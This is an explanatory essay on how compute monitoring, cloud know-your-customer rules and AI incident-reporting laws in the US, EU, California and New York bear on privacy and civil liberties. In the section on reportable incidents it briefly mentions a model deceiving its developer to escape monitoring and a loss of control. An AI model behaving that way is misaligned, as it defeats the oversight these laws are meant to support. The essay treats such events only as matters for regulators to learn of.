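# Civil-liberties limits on monitoring compute and AI developers for safety

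## How governments monitor AI development, and which liberties are at stake

Compute monitoring is the collection of records about the processing power used for artificial intelligence (AI), so that a government can learn who is building powerful AI systems, where, and on what scale. *Compute* means processing power, measured in chip hours or total arithmetic operations (FLOP). The United States and the European Union have both written rules that apply above a set amount of compute.

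*Oversight data* are records that a government collects, or orders companies to keep, to monitor AI development. They describe machines and the companies and individuals who use them, including who these users are, how they pay, when they work and, in the most intrusive cases, what they are working on. In the United States, such records raise questions under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, and the First Amendment, which protects speech and association.

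### Why compute

Developers produce an AI model from data in a *training run*, which uses tens of thousands of specialized chips for the largest models. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) estimate that the compute used for leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. A model's performance on the task it trains on improves predictably as compute rises, but particular abilities are harder to predict, so nobody can tell what a model will be able to do from the number of operations used to train it (its FLOP count).

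*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for monitoring compute. The paper, whose nineteen authors come from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, compares compute with the other technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and nobody can recall the copies. Chips are physical objects, so their owner can refuse access to them and an inspector can count them. A large cluster is also hard to hide, since 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

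The supply of AI chips is also concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML builds. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI, whose count does not capture every chip. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all of their hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A government can therefore monitor much of AI development if it can get information from a few *compute providers*, the companies that rent out computing power.

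The usual legal tool is the *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which a duty applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and imposes extra duties on its developer. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that both schemes relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

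### The case for visibility

Governments use compute as a proxy for dangerous abilities, although measuring those abilities directly would be better. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), they do so because developers often discover what a system can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it.

Sastry and colleagues point out that authorities cannot penalize a firm for ignoring legally required safety measures during training unless they learn of the violation. Policing only finished models would not be enough. A single copy runs on a small fraction of the hardware that trained it, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, and criminals or a hostile state could run a stolen one beyond regulators' reach. Some harms can also spread far from where a model is used, as with the design for a new pathogen. A model may also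 do damage inside the company that built it, before any release.

Secrecy also causes problems between states. The same paper cites the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure for a bigger American program. According to the paper, knowing how rivals use their compute might help states avoid a similar race, though openness could in some cases speed one up.

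All this makes a strong case for knowing about a small number of very large training runs, but the case is weaker for smaller ones. AlphaFold 2, which outperforms people at predicting how proteins fold, took fewer than $10^{23}$ operations, less than a thousandth of the old American reporting threshold. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability. A government that wants to keep up will feel pressure to lower its thresholds, and each reduction brings in smaller firms, universities and individuals whose work carries no special risk. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading labs, so a rule that covered cloud customers in general would collect many records about people who are not building very large models.

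Heim and colleagues argue that consumers lose almost no privacy if identity checks apply only to direct buyers of large amounts of AI compute. That seems right as long as the purchase threshold stays high. They also warn that intrusive versions could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and they add that "some things are better ungoverned."

### Where monitoring can happen

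A government can monitor at the chip, at the data center, through the cloud account or through the developer.

A chip can show how many operations it has performed and, if a registry tracks its sales, who is supposed to have it. The H100 already has counters for operations and power, but its designers meant them for debugging. Ansari cites an estimate that a proper on-chip meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to carry one.

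A data center's electricity use shows that a large cluster exists and roughly how heavily it is being used, but electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation.

Cloud providers already keep records of who rents which chips and for how long, for billing and fraud detection. But each provider sees only its own customers, and a customer can split a job among several providers.

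Developers can disclose information that governments cannot get by measuring compute use, such as a model's purpose and the results of its safety tests, but governments then depend on developers to report it honestly.

Of the hardware monitoring methods, only measuring electricity use and checking cloud providers' records work today. Only the records include customers' names, which makes cloud accounts the natural place for a government to begin monitoring but also raises the first privacy problems.

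### From total usage to customer content

What a record contains matters more for privacy than where it came from. The kinds of oversight data form a rough ladder, with the least intrusive first:

1. Total usage, such as the chip hours that a customer bought in a month. Even this can settle something, since a customer who bought too few cannot have trained a frontier model.
2. Customer identity and payment. A *know-your-customer (KYC) rule*, an idea from banking, obliges a business to verify and record who its customers are. For compute, the proposals extend to beneficial owners, key personnel and the stated purpose of the work. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, has objected that such rules conflict with privacy regulation, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026).
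3. Network and workload measurements: power draw, bandwidth, how busy the processors are. Ansari reports that software working from such signals has picked out AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Internet traffic gives clues as well. A cluster that serves a model to the public needs a constant flow of it, while a cluster in training usually reads data stored on site.
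4. A developer's internal reports, for instance on a planned training run or on safety tests. Inside some labs only a select group of employees may see such details. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator who gathered them from competing firms would be holding a "uniquely attractive target" for spies.
5. Customer content: the data, code and documents that customers store or process, and what they type into a model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* describes a restrained version, in which an automated system keeps and inspects logs only when it detects a particular misuse such as pathogen development. Such a system still has to process the activity of innocent customers in order to pass over it.

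Lawyers usually divide this material more simply, into *content*, which is what a customer stores or computes, and *non-content data*, which is what the provider records about the service, such as identity, payment and usage. Neither scheme perfectly reflects how intrusive it is to collect a piece of information. A company's safety report may contain nothing about any private person, while a payment record can reveal someone's employer. Workload measurements count as non-content data, yet their main purpose is to infer what the customer is computing.

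### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment forbids the government from conducting unreasonable searches and seizures. A warrant requires probable cause and must describe the place to search and the things to seize. Whether these protections apply therefore depends largely on whether an official act counts as a "search."

The test for a Fourth Amendment search comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967). Federal agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth that Charles Katz was using to pass on gambling information. The Supreme Court held that this was a search even though the agents never entered the booth, because the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places." Justice Harlan's concurrence stated the rule in the form that lasted: a person must have shown an actual expectation of privacy, and society must be prepared to recognize that expectation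 as reasonable. American lawyers call an expectation that meets both conditions a *reasonable expectation of privacy*.

Under the *third-party doctrine*, the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect information that a person voluntarily gives to a business, because the person takes the risk that the business will pass it on. Two cases from the 1970s show how broadly the doctrine applies.

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), Treasury agents investigating an illegal distillery subpoenaed two banks, which turned over Mitch Miller's checks, deposit slips and statements without telling him. The Supreme Court held that Miller had no Fourth Amendment interest in these documents because they were the banks' own business records and contained information he had voluntarily given the banks.

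In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a robbery victim was getting threatening calls from a man who said he was the robber. Police, without a warrant, asked the telephone company to record the numbers that a suspect, Smith, dialed from his home, and the company did so. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search because Smith had conveyed the numbers to the company to make his calls and had assumed the risk that it would reveal them.

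A cloud customer's identity, payment and usage records look a good deal like the checks in *Miller*. Customer content looks more like the conversation in *Katz*, and the Court in *Smith* stressed that the pen register recorded no content. Workload measurements, such as a graph of power consumption, fit neither case well, because customers hardly choose to hand them over in the way they choose to hand over a credit card number.

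*Miller* also nearly settles the legal status of a KYC rule. The federal Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep the records, and the Court held that this requirement gave the depositor no new protection. But the depositor had not raised the First Amendment, and the Court noted in a footnote that the case involved neither a blanket reporting requirement nor an improper inquiry into protected associations. A rule that made providers report every large customer to an agency would look more like a blanket reporting requirement.

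The First Amendment bears on compelled reports in another way. A government that makes a company publish information about its products is regulating the company's speech, as Sokhansanj and Arnold explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026).

The Supreme Court has also narrowed the third-party doctrine. In June 2026 it held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location records from Google, and it contrasted those records with the telephone numbers and bank records in older cases on the doctrine.

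### Collecting, keeping, combining and using

*Smith* and *Miller* both concerned the moment when the government obtains a record, but a monitoring program continues well after that. Someone *collects* a record, by creating or acquiring it, and someone *keeps* it, for a month or for decades. An agency may *combine* it with other records about the same person or company. Officials then *use* the result, perhaps to inspect a lab or for a purpose unrelated to AI.

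A legislature can limit each of these separately. It could let an agency collect customers' names but require the agency to delete them after a year. It could allow long storage but forbid matching the data against tax or immigration files, or allow the matching only to enforce AI law. Two programs that collect the same data can therefore affect privacy very differently.

Combining is the hardest of the four to judge from the records themselves. Suppose a graduate student rents enough chips to cross a reporting threshold. Her usage total reveals little. Her payment details show who funds the work, and the provider's connection logs show roughly where and when she logs in. A second provider's records might show which colleagues share her account. Together, these records give a fair picture of her working life and colleagues, even though nobody gathered them to watch her. The *mosaic theory*,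 which remains contested, holds that combining such information can amount to a search even when no single piece is protected.

That example shows what can be called a *surveillance capability*, the power to use existing records to learn about people whom nobody collected those records to watch. It can arise without bad intentions and exist for years before an official uses it. Any rule on compute or AI developers therefore raises the question of when the records kept for safety create such a capability. Sastry and colleagues, who favor more visibility, raise a version of this question about one of their own proposals, an international registry of AI chips. They want to know how corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse the registry before anyone sets it up.

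## Identifying cloud customers: the 2024 US proposal and the 2026 remote-access rule

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require compute providers to identify and verify their largest AI customers. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to check who was renting advanced chips, so a Chinese company that could not legally buy these chips could rent them without the government knowing.

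The scheme's threshold would be roughly the amount of compute used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have qualified in 2023. Egan and Heim expected that number to grow and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly with industry.

Egan and Heim argue that a provider can run the scheme without looking at any customer's code or data, because it already bills by the chip hour and can convert chip hours into operations. An Nvidia H100, for example, performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second at a precision common in training, or $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ an hour. A customer would need at least 28 million chip hours to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP, and in practice two or three times as many, since chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. They suggest automatic warnings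 at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cutting off a customer who crosses it without completing the identity check.

Customers above the threshold would still have to hand over a good deal of personal information. The suggested file includes the names of directors and board members, as well as the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number of key personnel and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company). Providers would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile. The suggested warning signs include managers affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern, and logins from internet addresses there. Providers could comply without reading customers' code, but they would have to assess customers' nationality, academic ties and location.

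The plan is also weaker at establishing what the compute is for. Customers would state a purpose, but Egan and Heim concede that providers would struggle to verify it, because training and running a model both use chips intensively. They propose checking how the customer wants the chips networked, which is usually on the order form. Customers might also split a project among several providers, much as bank depositors split cash deposits to stay under a reporting limit. To catch them, providers would have to compare customer lists, which may raise antitrust problems. So the promise not to read anyone's code is convincing when providers measure how much compute a customer has used, but less convincing when they try to determine its purpose.

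### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

Egan and Heim suggested building on Executive Order 13984, which President Trump had signed in January 2021 after hackers linked to Russia broke into government networks. The order required the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Three years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, published the draft regulation in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

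The draft drew on two executive orders. Trump's order called for identity checks on foreign customers, record-keeping and a power to block particular foreign accounts. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added reports on large training runs and a duty to make foreign resellers check their own customers. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency.

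Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the identity checks had no compute threshold, so they would have covered someone renting a cheap server for a personal website. They applied to "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networking on which customers run software of their own choosing. Commerce defined this to include free trials, small virtual servers, proxy services and the services that translate website names into network addresses.

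Providers would collect a minimum set of details from every prospective customer:

- name and address
- the means and source of payment
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the IP addresses (the numbers that identify a connection to the internet) from which the customer used or managed the account.

Providers would collect the same details about beneficial owners, defined as people who hold at least 25% of a customer or exercise substantial control over it. They would then have to verify only the foreign ones, using any method that gave them a reasonable belief about who the person was. Americans' details would be collected too, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign until it has asked all of them. Commerce dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, which it thought unduly burdensome and unnecessary. Its proposal would have gathered less about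 each customer than Egan and Heim's, but it would have covered every customer rather than a few.

Providers would keep the verification records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account, so that law enforcement could obtain them if it later suspected the account of hosting malicious activity. Only employees with a need to know could see them. Commerce asked for comments on whether to require secure deletion of the records if an account proved to belong only to Americans, but did not propose that requirement. Providers would keep the customer files themselves and send Commerce a description of their identification programs and a yearly certification, which would include how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer.

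The 2024 proposal would have required a cloud provider to report to Commerce when it knew that a foreign person was renting compute that could train a large AI model capable of helping with hacking or other malicious online activity. The provider would have had to disclose the training run and the customer's identifying details. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) lists further fields: the compute the customer expected to use, start and completion dates, information about the model, and the customer's cybersecurity practices, including past breaches. Providers do not normally hold most of this information, so they would have had to ask the customer for it.

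Commerce never said exactly which models would count. It listed uses such as finding software vulnerabilities, tricking people into revealing information and generating disinformation, and a model qualified if it could "aid or automate" them. Almost any capable language model can aid some of these, so the practical limit had to come from technical conditions, which Commerce planned to publish later and which "may include" an amount of training compute. Until then, Biden's order set the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations. But Commerce meant to set and update the conditions through interpretive rules. US agencies can normally issue these without inviting public comment, so Commerce could have brought in many more customers without another consultation.

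The vagueness matters for privacy because it would have given providers that feared prosecution a reason to look more closely at what their customers were doing. Under Commerce's definition, a provider "knew" of a training run if it was aware of a high probability that one was happening, and Commerce could infer that awareness from willful avoidance of the facts. Violations carried civil or criminal penalties. A provider's billing records show how many chip hours a customer used, but not whether a model might help a hacker.

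### Objections to the proposal, and the replies

In 2021, Commerce had already consulted the public on the identity checks alone and received 21 comments. Commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers, though some predicted that competent hackers would get around the checks. Most expected extra costs. Several cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's privacy law. Commerce replied that it had tried to make the draft consistent with such laws, on the basis that either they did not protect the information or an exemption applied, but it did not say which exemption.

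The 2024 comments were sharper. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the harm to companies, to internet users worldwide who value the security of their information, and ultimately to national security. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) accepted the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers, but predicted that the rule would be ineffective and would make American cloud companies less competitive. It also warned that creating and sharing customer information would bring new privacy risks. That objection is hard to dismiss, since a provider's records of names, payment sources and IP addresses for every account would be worth stealing.

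Unlike the cloud companies that opposed the idea, Microsoft had called for know-your-customer checks on advanced AI in 2023. Egan and Heim expected the biggest providers to absorb the cost easily, but the 2024 draft also covered small hosting firms and resellers, and Commerce asked whether small resellers would find it harder to comply. The draft would have let American resellers adopt their supplier's program, and providers could have applied for an exemption if they followed good security practices against abuse.

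Allison and Triolo, who both work in geopolitical consulting, thought the information might be too poor to help officials judge a risk. They also doubted how far the emergency-powers law could support the rules, and expected trouble from allies. A group of French AI experts had already warned President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets. Allison and Triolo noted that US officials could answer that the rules were narrowly targeted and would at first apply to a few foreign companies rich enough to train the most advanced models. This is a fair defense of the training-run reports, but not of the identity checks, which covered every customer of every provider.

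### What survived the revocation

Commerce intended to issue a final rule by the end of 2024 but did not, and in January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, which had called for the training-run reports and the checks by foreign resellers. The identity checks rest on Trump's 2021 order, which he did not revoke, so Commerce could still finalize them. Reviving the training-run reports would require a new order or a statute.

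Commerce had meanwhile tried to control compute by restricting chip exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the Biden administration's last week, would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different countries, and for certain models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Industry and allied governments protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and never did.

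According to the law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over the cloud was not subject to export rules. A data center in Malaysia could therefore still buy American chips and rent them remotely to a company in Shanghai that could not have imported them.

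A narrower rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, allowed case-by-case licenses for selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, provided the recipient had "demonstrated sufficient security procedures". According to the law firm Pillsbury, these included the buyer's own know-your-customer procedures for keeping out unauthorized remote users.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

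The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026, and formally removed the 2025 framework. The agency said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current official term for AI.

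Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that gives certain companies a "significant" volume of computing power, directly or indirectly. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The Bureau decides applications case by case.

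The rule also covers chips already delivered. If an overseas data center later starts serving such companies, its owner or operator needs a license. Data centers that were already serving them have 90 days to get one if they want to continue, or face future export restrictions.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, at one data center or across several that work as a unified whole. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 H100s to reach the threshold, and fewer of the newer chips.

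That is low for frontier AI. At full capacity, 760 H100s would take more than four years to perform $10^{26}$ operations. The new threshold uses total processing performance, which measures how much hardware a customer can access at once rather than how many operations the hardware has performed, as a FLOP threshold does, so a company can cross it without training anything.

The 2026 rule affects American cloud accounts less than the 2024 proposal would have. Its controls apply to chips bound for overseas data centers, so on its face it does not cover a foreign customer who rents chips inside the United States. It also creates no general register of users.

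The rule requires paperwork mostly from companies that ship or host chips. License applicants have to tell the Bureau about their transactions. The rule also adds a license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of onward smuggling. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from that requirement if the party shipping the chips meets certain reporting duties. That reporting covers the shipment of hardware but not each cloud customer who later uses it.

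The important requirement for customers is "robust due diligence", which data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters must perform. It must cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. The Bureau's summary describes what a company must find out but, unlike the 2024 draft, does not list specific fields. Lawyers and compliance departments will have to work out which details to collect, using the terms of the rule as a guide.

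A data center will need to know where a customer's headquarters are and who owns its parent. Because indirect access counts, it will want the same information about its resellers' customers. It will have to check again from time to time, since a takeover could turn a permitted customer into one that needs a license. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products or posts to show people on shopping sites and social media. To rely on that exemption, a data center needs some idea of what its customer is running, so it could accept a signed statement or look at the workload.

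Companies also have reasons to gather more information than they need, since annoying a customer with questions is a smaller risk than losing their supply of chips. Export regulations already require them to keep records of controlled transactions for five years, compared with the two years that Commerce proposed in 2024 for identity checks. Morrison Foerster advises data center operators to review their customer checks promptly, and advises those with several sites to consider serving customers from the listed countries on separate compute.

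The public could not comment on the rule before it took effect. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice. Commerce is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster expects industry to focus on the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers, and calls some of the Bureau's statements about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable". Commenters concerned about privacy would do better to request a limit on what "robust" diligence must include and a deadline for deleting the information collected.

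### Users abroad and at home

Foreign customers have the least protection in American courts. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), American drug agents had searched a suspect's homes in Mexico without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to a search of property abroad owned by a foreigner with no significant voluntary connection to the United States. A researcher in Jakarta whose cloud provider checks her employer's shareholders to meet US requirements would struggle to get a court to hear a Fourth Amendment claim. She may have rights against the provider under her own country's data protection law.

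That conflict worries other governments. Allison and Triolo recall the backlash in France against the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that helps American authorities obtain data from servers abroad, and Europe's lasting resentment of the mass surveillance Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. They thought cloud identity rules might give European privacy activists new grounds to challenge data transfers to the United States. They propose instead that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information under agreed criteria. American cloud companies would then only confirm that a developer had filed its report. This would spare most foreign users from routine reporting to Washington, but it would give the information to their own governments, some of which are less restrained than the American one.

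For Americans, the risk comes mainly from the 2024 proposal. The Commerce Department justified it by citing foreign threats, but it would also have left providers holding the names, payment sources and IP addresses of their domestic customers. Under *Miller*, the bank-records case, those customers would have had a weak claim to stop the government from obtaining most of this information. If Congress later wanted to monitor domestic AI developers, providers would already have the records, and Congress would only have to change their permitted use. Egan and Heim present this flexibility as an advantage because the same checks could enforce future domestic safety rules.

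Identity checks would also reduce the anonymity of people who rent small servers to publish anonymously. The Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), but the law in that case required authors to print their names on the leaflets. Identity checks would reveal a publisher's name to the hosting company, and through it perhaps to the police, but not to readers. It is uncertain whether *McIntyre* would apply to such checks. A high compute threshold, such as millions of chip hours, would avoid the problem because running a blog takes far less.

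### What a provider can object to on its own behalf

Cloud companies have Fourth Amendment rights in their business records, which they can assert even where their customers cannot. These rights are fairly weak against a well-drafted demand for information. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to file reports showing that they were complying with an earlier order about their pricing and sales practices. The Supreme Court upheld the demand, and said it would have done so even if the Commission had acted from "nothing more than official curiosity". The demand must be within the agency's legal authority and not too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant to the agency's inquiry.

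A duty to report training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP would easily pass that test if a valid law authorized it. The 2024 draft would have been more vulnerable. Its authority for those reports ended when Biden's order was revoked, and until Commerce published its technical conditions, a demand that depended on whether a model "could be used" for hacking could have been challenged as indefinite.

Providers have a better argument against inspection on demand. Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle and method of payment, keep the register for 90 days, and show it to any police officer who asked. Refusing was a crime. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection requirement 5–4 because hotels had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before being punished. An administrative subpoena, which an officer can issue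 without probable cause and a hotel can challenge in court, would have been enough.

The hotels had not contested the duty to keep the register, and the Court left that duty in place. *Patel* therefore offers cloud companies little help against a requirement to collect and store customer details, though it does help them if officials want to browse the files. The government could argue that the ruling doesn't apply because cloud computing is a closely regulated industry, where officials may inspect with fewer formalities, but the Court said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards.

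Bulk reporting is a separate problem because the government receives everyone's records without having to ask about anyone in particular. To find illegal short-term rentals, New York City passed a law in 2018 requiring home-rental platforms to send it monthly data on their listings, including hosts' names and addresses, nights rented, and the money involved. Airbnb and a competitor sued, and in *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), federal district judge Paul Engelmayer blocked the law before it took effect. He found that the platforms had their own privacy interest in the records, partly because they kept them confidential for competitive reasons, and that the city had no precedent for taking business records on that scale without suspicion of particular hosts. The city later settled for quarterly reports on fewer listings.

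One district judge's preliminary ruling binds no other court, and *Morton Salt* favors the government. Still, the ruling suggests that the number of people in a report matters. A monthly file on every customer who rents a few hundred chips would look much more like the one New York demanded than a report on a few foreign developers of very large models, which looks like an ordinary regulatory filing. The government would need a better reason for the monthly file than convenience. Because the right belongs to the provider, a court could apply it even if every customer in the file is a foreigner living abroad.

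But a court can rule only if someone sues. Hotels and rental platforms had little to lose by suing. Cloud companies have more to lose, because they depend on the Commerce Department for export licenses and on other agencies for contracts. Their customers may never learn that a report exists, though the 2024 draft would at least have required providers to tell customers about the disclosure of their identifying information.

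## Reports that AI developers must file in Europe, California and New York

Cloud records show how much compute a customer used, but only the developer knows what the training run produced. The European Union, California and New York therefore make the developers of the largest models report on their own work. The three laws require similar information but differ in who may read it and how they treat the people who appear in it.

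The EU's AI Act came first. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the duties that have applied since August 2, 2025. Developers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation and publish a summary of the training content. If a model exceeds the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold for systemic risk, its developer must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the text of Article 52 in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*.

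The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets the compute threshold ten times higher and also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, but any developer above the compute threshold has to report incidents. New York's RAISE Act borrows much of California's wording and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

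| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than $10^{25}$ FLOP | More than $10^{26}$ FLOP | More than $10^{26}$ FLOP |
| Deadline for incident reports | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | The Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, the police or another suitable authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for urgent cases, as in California |
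| Public documents | Summary of training content | Safety framework; a report on each new model | As in California, plus a list of registered developers |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and confidential business information | Incident, internal-risk and employee reports are exempt from public records requests | Incident and internal-risk reports are exempt |
| Sharing | National authorities, and foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Any other governmental entity |
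| Whistleblowers | EU Whistleblower Directive | Specific protection for safety staff | No section of its own |

The EU deadline is vague, but a voluntary code of practice, which most leading Western developers signed in 2025, sets specific ones. Signatories promise a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

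### What counts as an incident

California and New York define a reportable incident narrowly. It covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without human supervision. It also covers stolen model weights or a loss of control that leads to death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the catastrophic risk.

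The EU defines a serious incident more broadly than California does. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), the EU definition includes one person's death or serious harm to their health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If a user died after months of conversations with a chatbot, and the developer concluded that the conversations contributed, the death could be a serious incident in the EU. It would not normally be one in California, because only one person died and nobody lost control of the model. An investigator would want to read the conversations, which might be the most private record the person left.

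California's reporting form must cover only four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. New York's form covers the same four. Neither requires a name or a transcript, which is good for privacy. But neither law forbids developers from attaching them, and a company under suspicion may choose to send more than it needs to. Members of the public can also file incident reports and name anyone in them.

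### Who appears in the file

New York requires a large developer to register with the state and give the names and contact details of three people who will answer officials' questions. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% or did so in the past five years. The state publishes a list of registered developers, without the contact details. The Act does not require the state to omit the owners, and its records exemption does not mention registration statements, so an owner who objected to disclosure would have to rely on New York's general exemptions for privacy and trade secrets.

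Whistleblowers are more exposed, because what they report can identify them. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Only California's general whistleblower law protects other staff.

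New York's drafters removed whistleblower protections from the state's AI safety law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts had contained them, along with third-party audits. New York's labor law still forbids retaliation against workers who report illegal conduct or a substantial danger to public safety. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It generally forbids officials to reveal a whistleblower's identity to anyone except the staff handling the case, unless the whistleblower consents.

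Red-teamers test a model by trying to make it misbehave. Their tests produce logs in which a named person repeatedly asks for help with a pathogen or a break-in, and an official who received such a log without its context could easily mistake the tester for a suspect. Both state laws require large developers to publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in risk assessments, but not to name the evaluators.

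Users are by far the largest group. A report on a model that helped with a cyberattack will probably describe the person who was using it, and perhaps others whose accounts the company examined to find that person. The Stored Communications Act, a US federal law from 1986, generally bars companies that carry or store the public's messages from voluntarily giving the content to the government, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. It is unclear how far the law covers chatbot conversations.

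### Where the reports can go

In California, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. That list doesn't include the privacy of the people in the reports. The attorney general must protect employees' confidentiality in the yearly statistics on whistleblowing, but the clause on sharing the reports themselves doesn't require this.

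Under SB 53, large developers send the state summary reports on their internal use of their models every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Only these reports are restricted to officials with a "specific need to know." The law does not limit what a federal agency may do with an incident report it obtains. In an immigration case, for example, an agency could use a report written to explain a safety failure against the user described in it.

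New York's officials have more discretion than California's over sharing what developers file. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that they may send incident reports to other government bodies, including the attorney general. The Act lets them share the internal-risk summaries too. They "may consider" trade secrets and security, while Californian officials must. Reports stay exempt from New York's public records law after a transfer, but a state exemption cannot bind a federal agency. Neither state sets a date for deleting any of the information filed.

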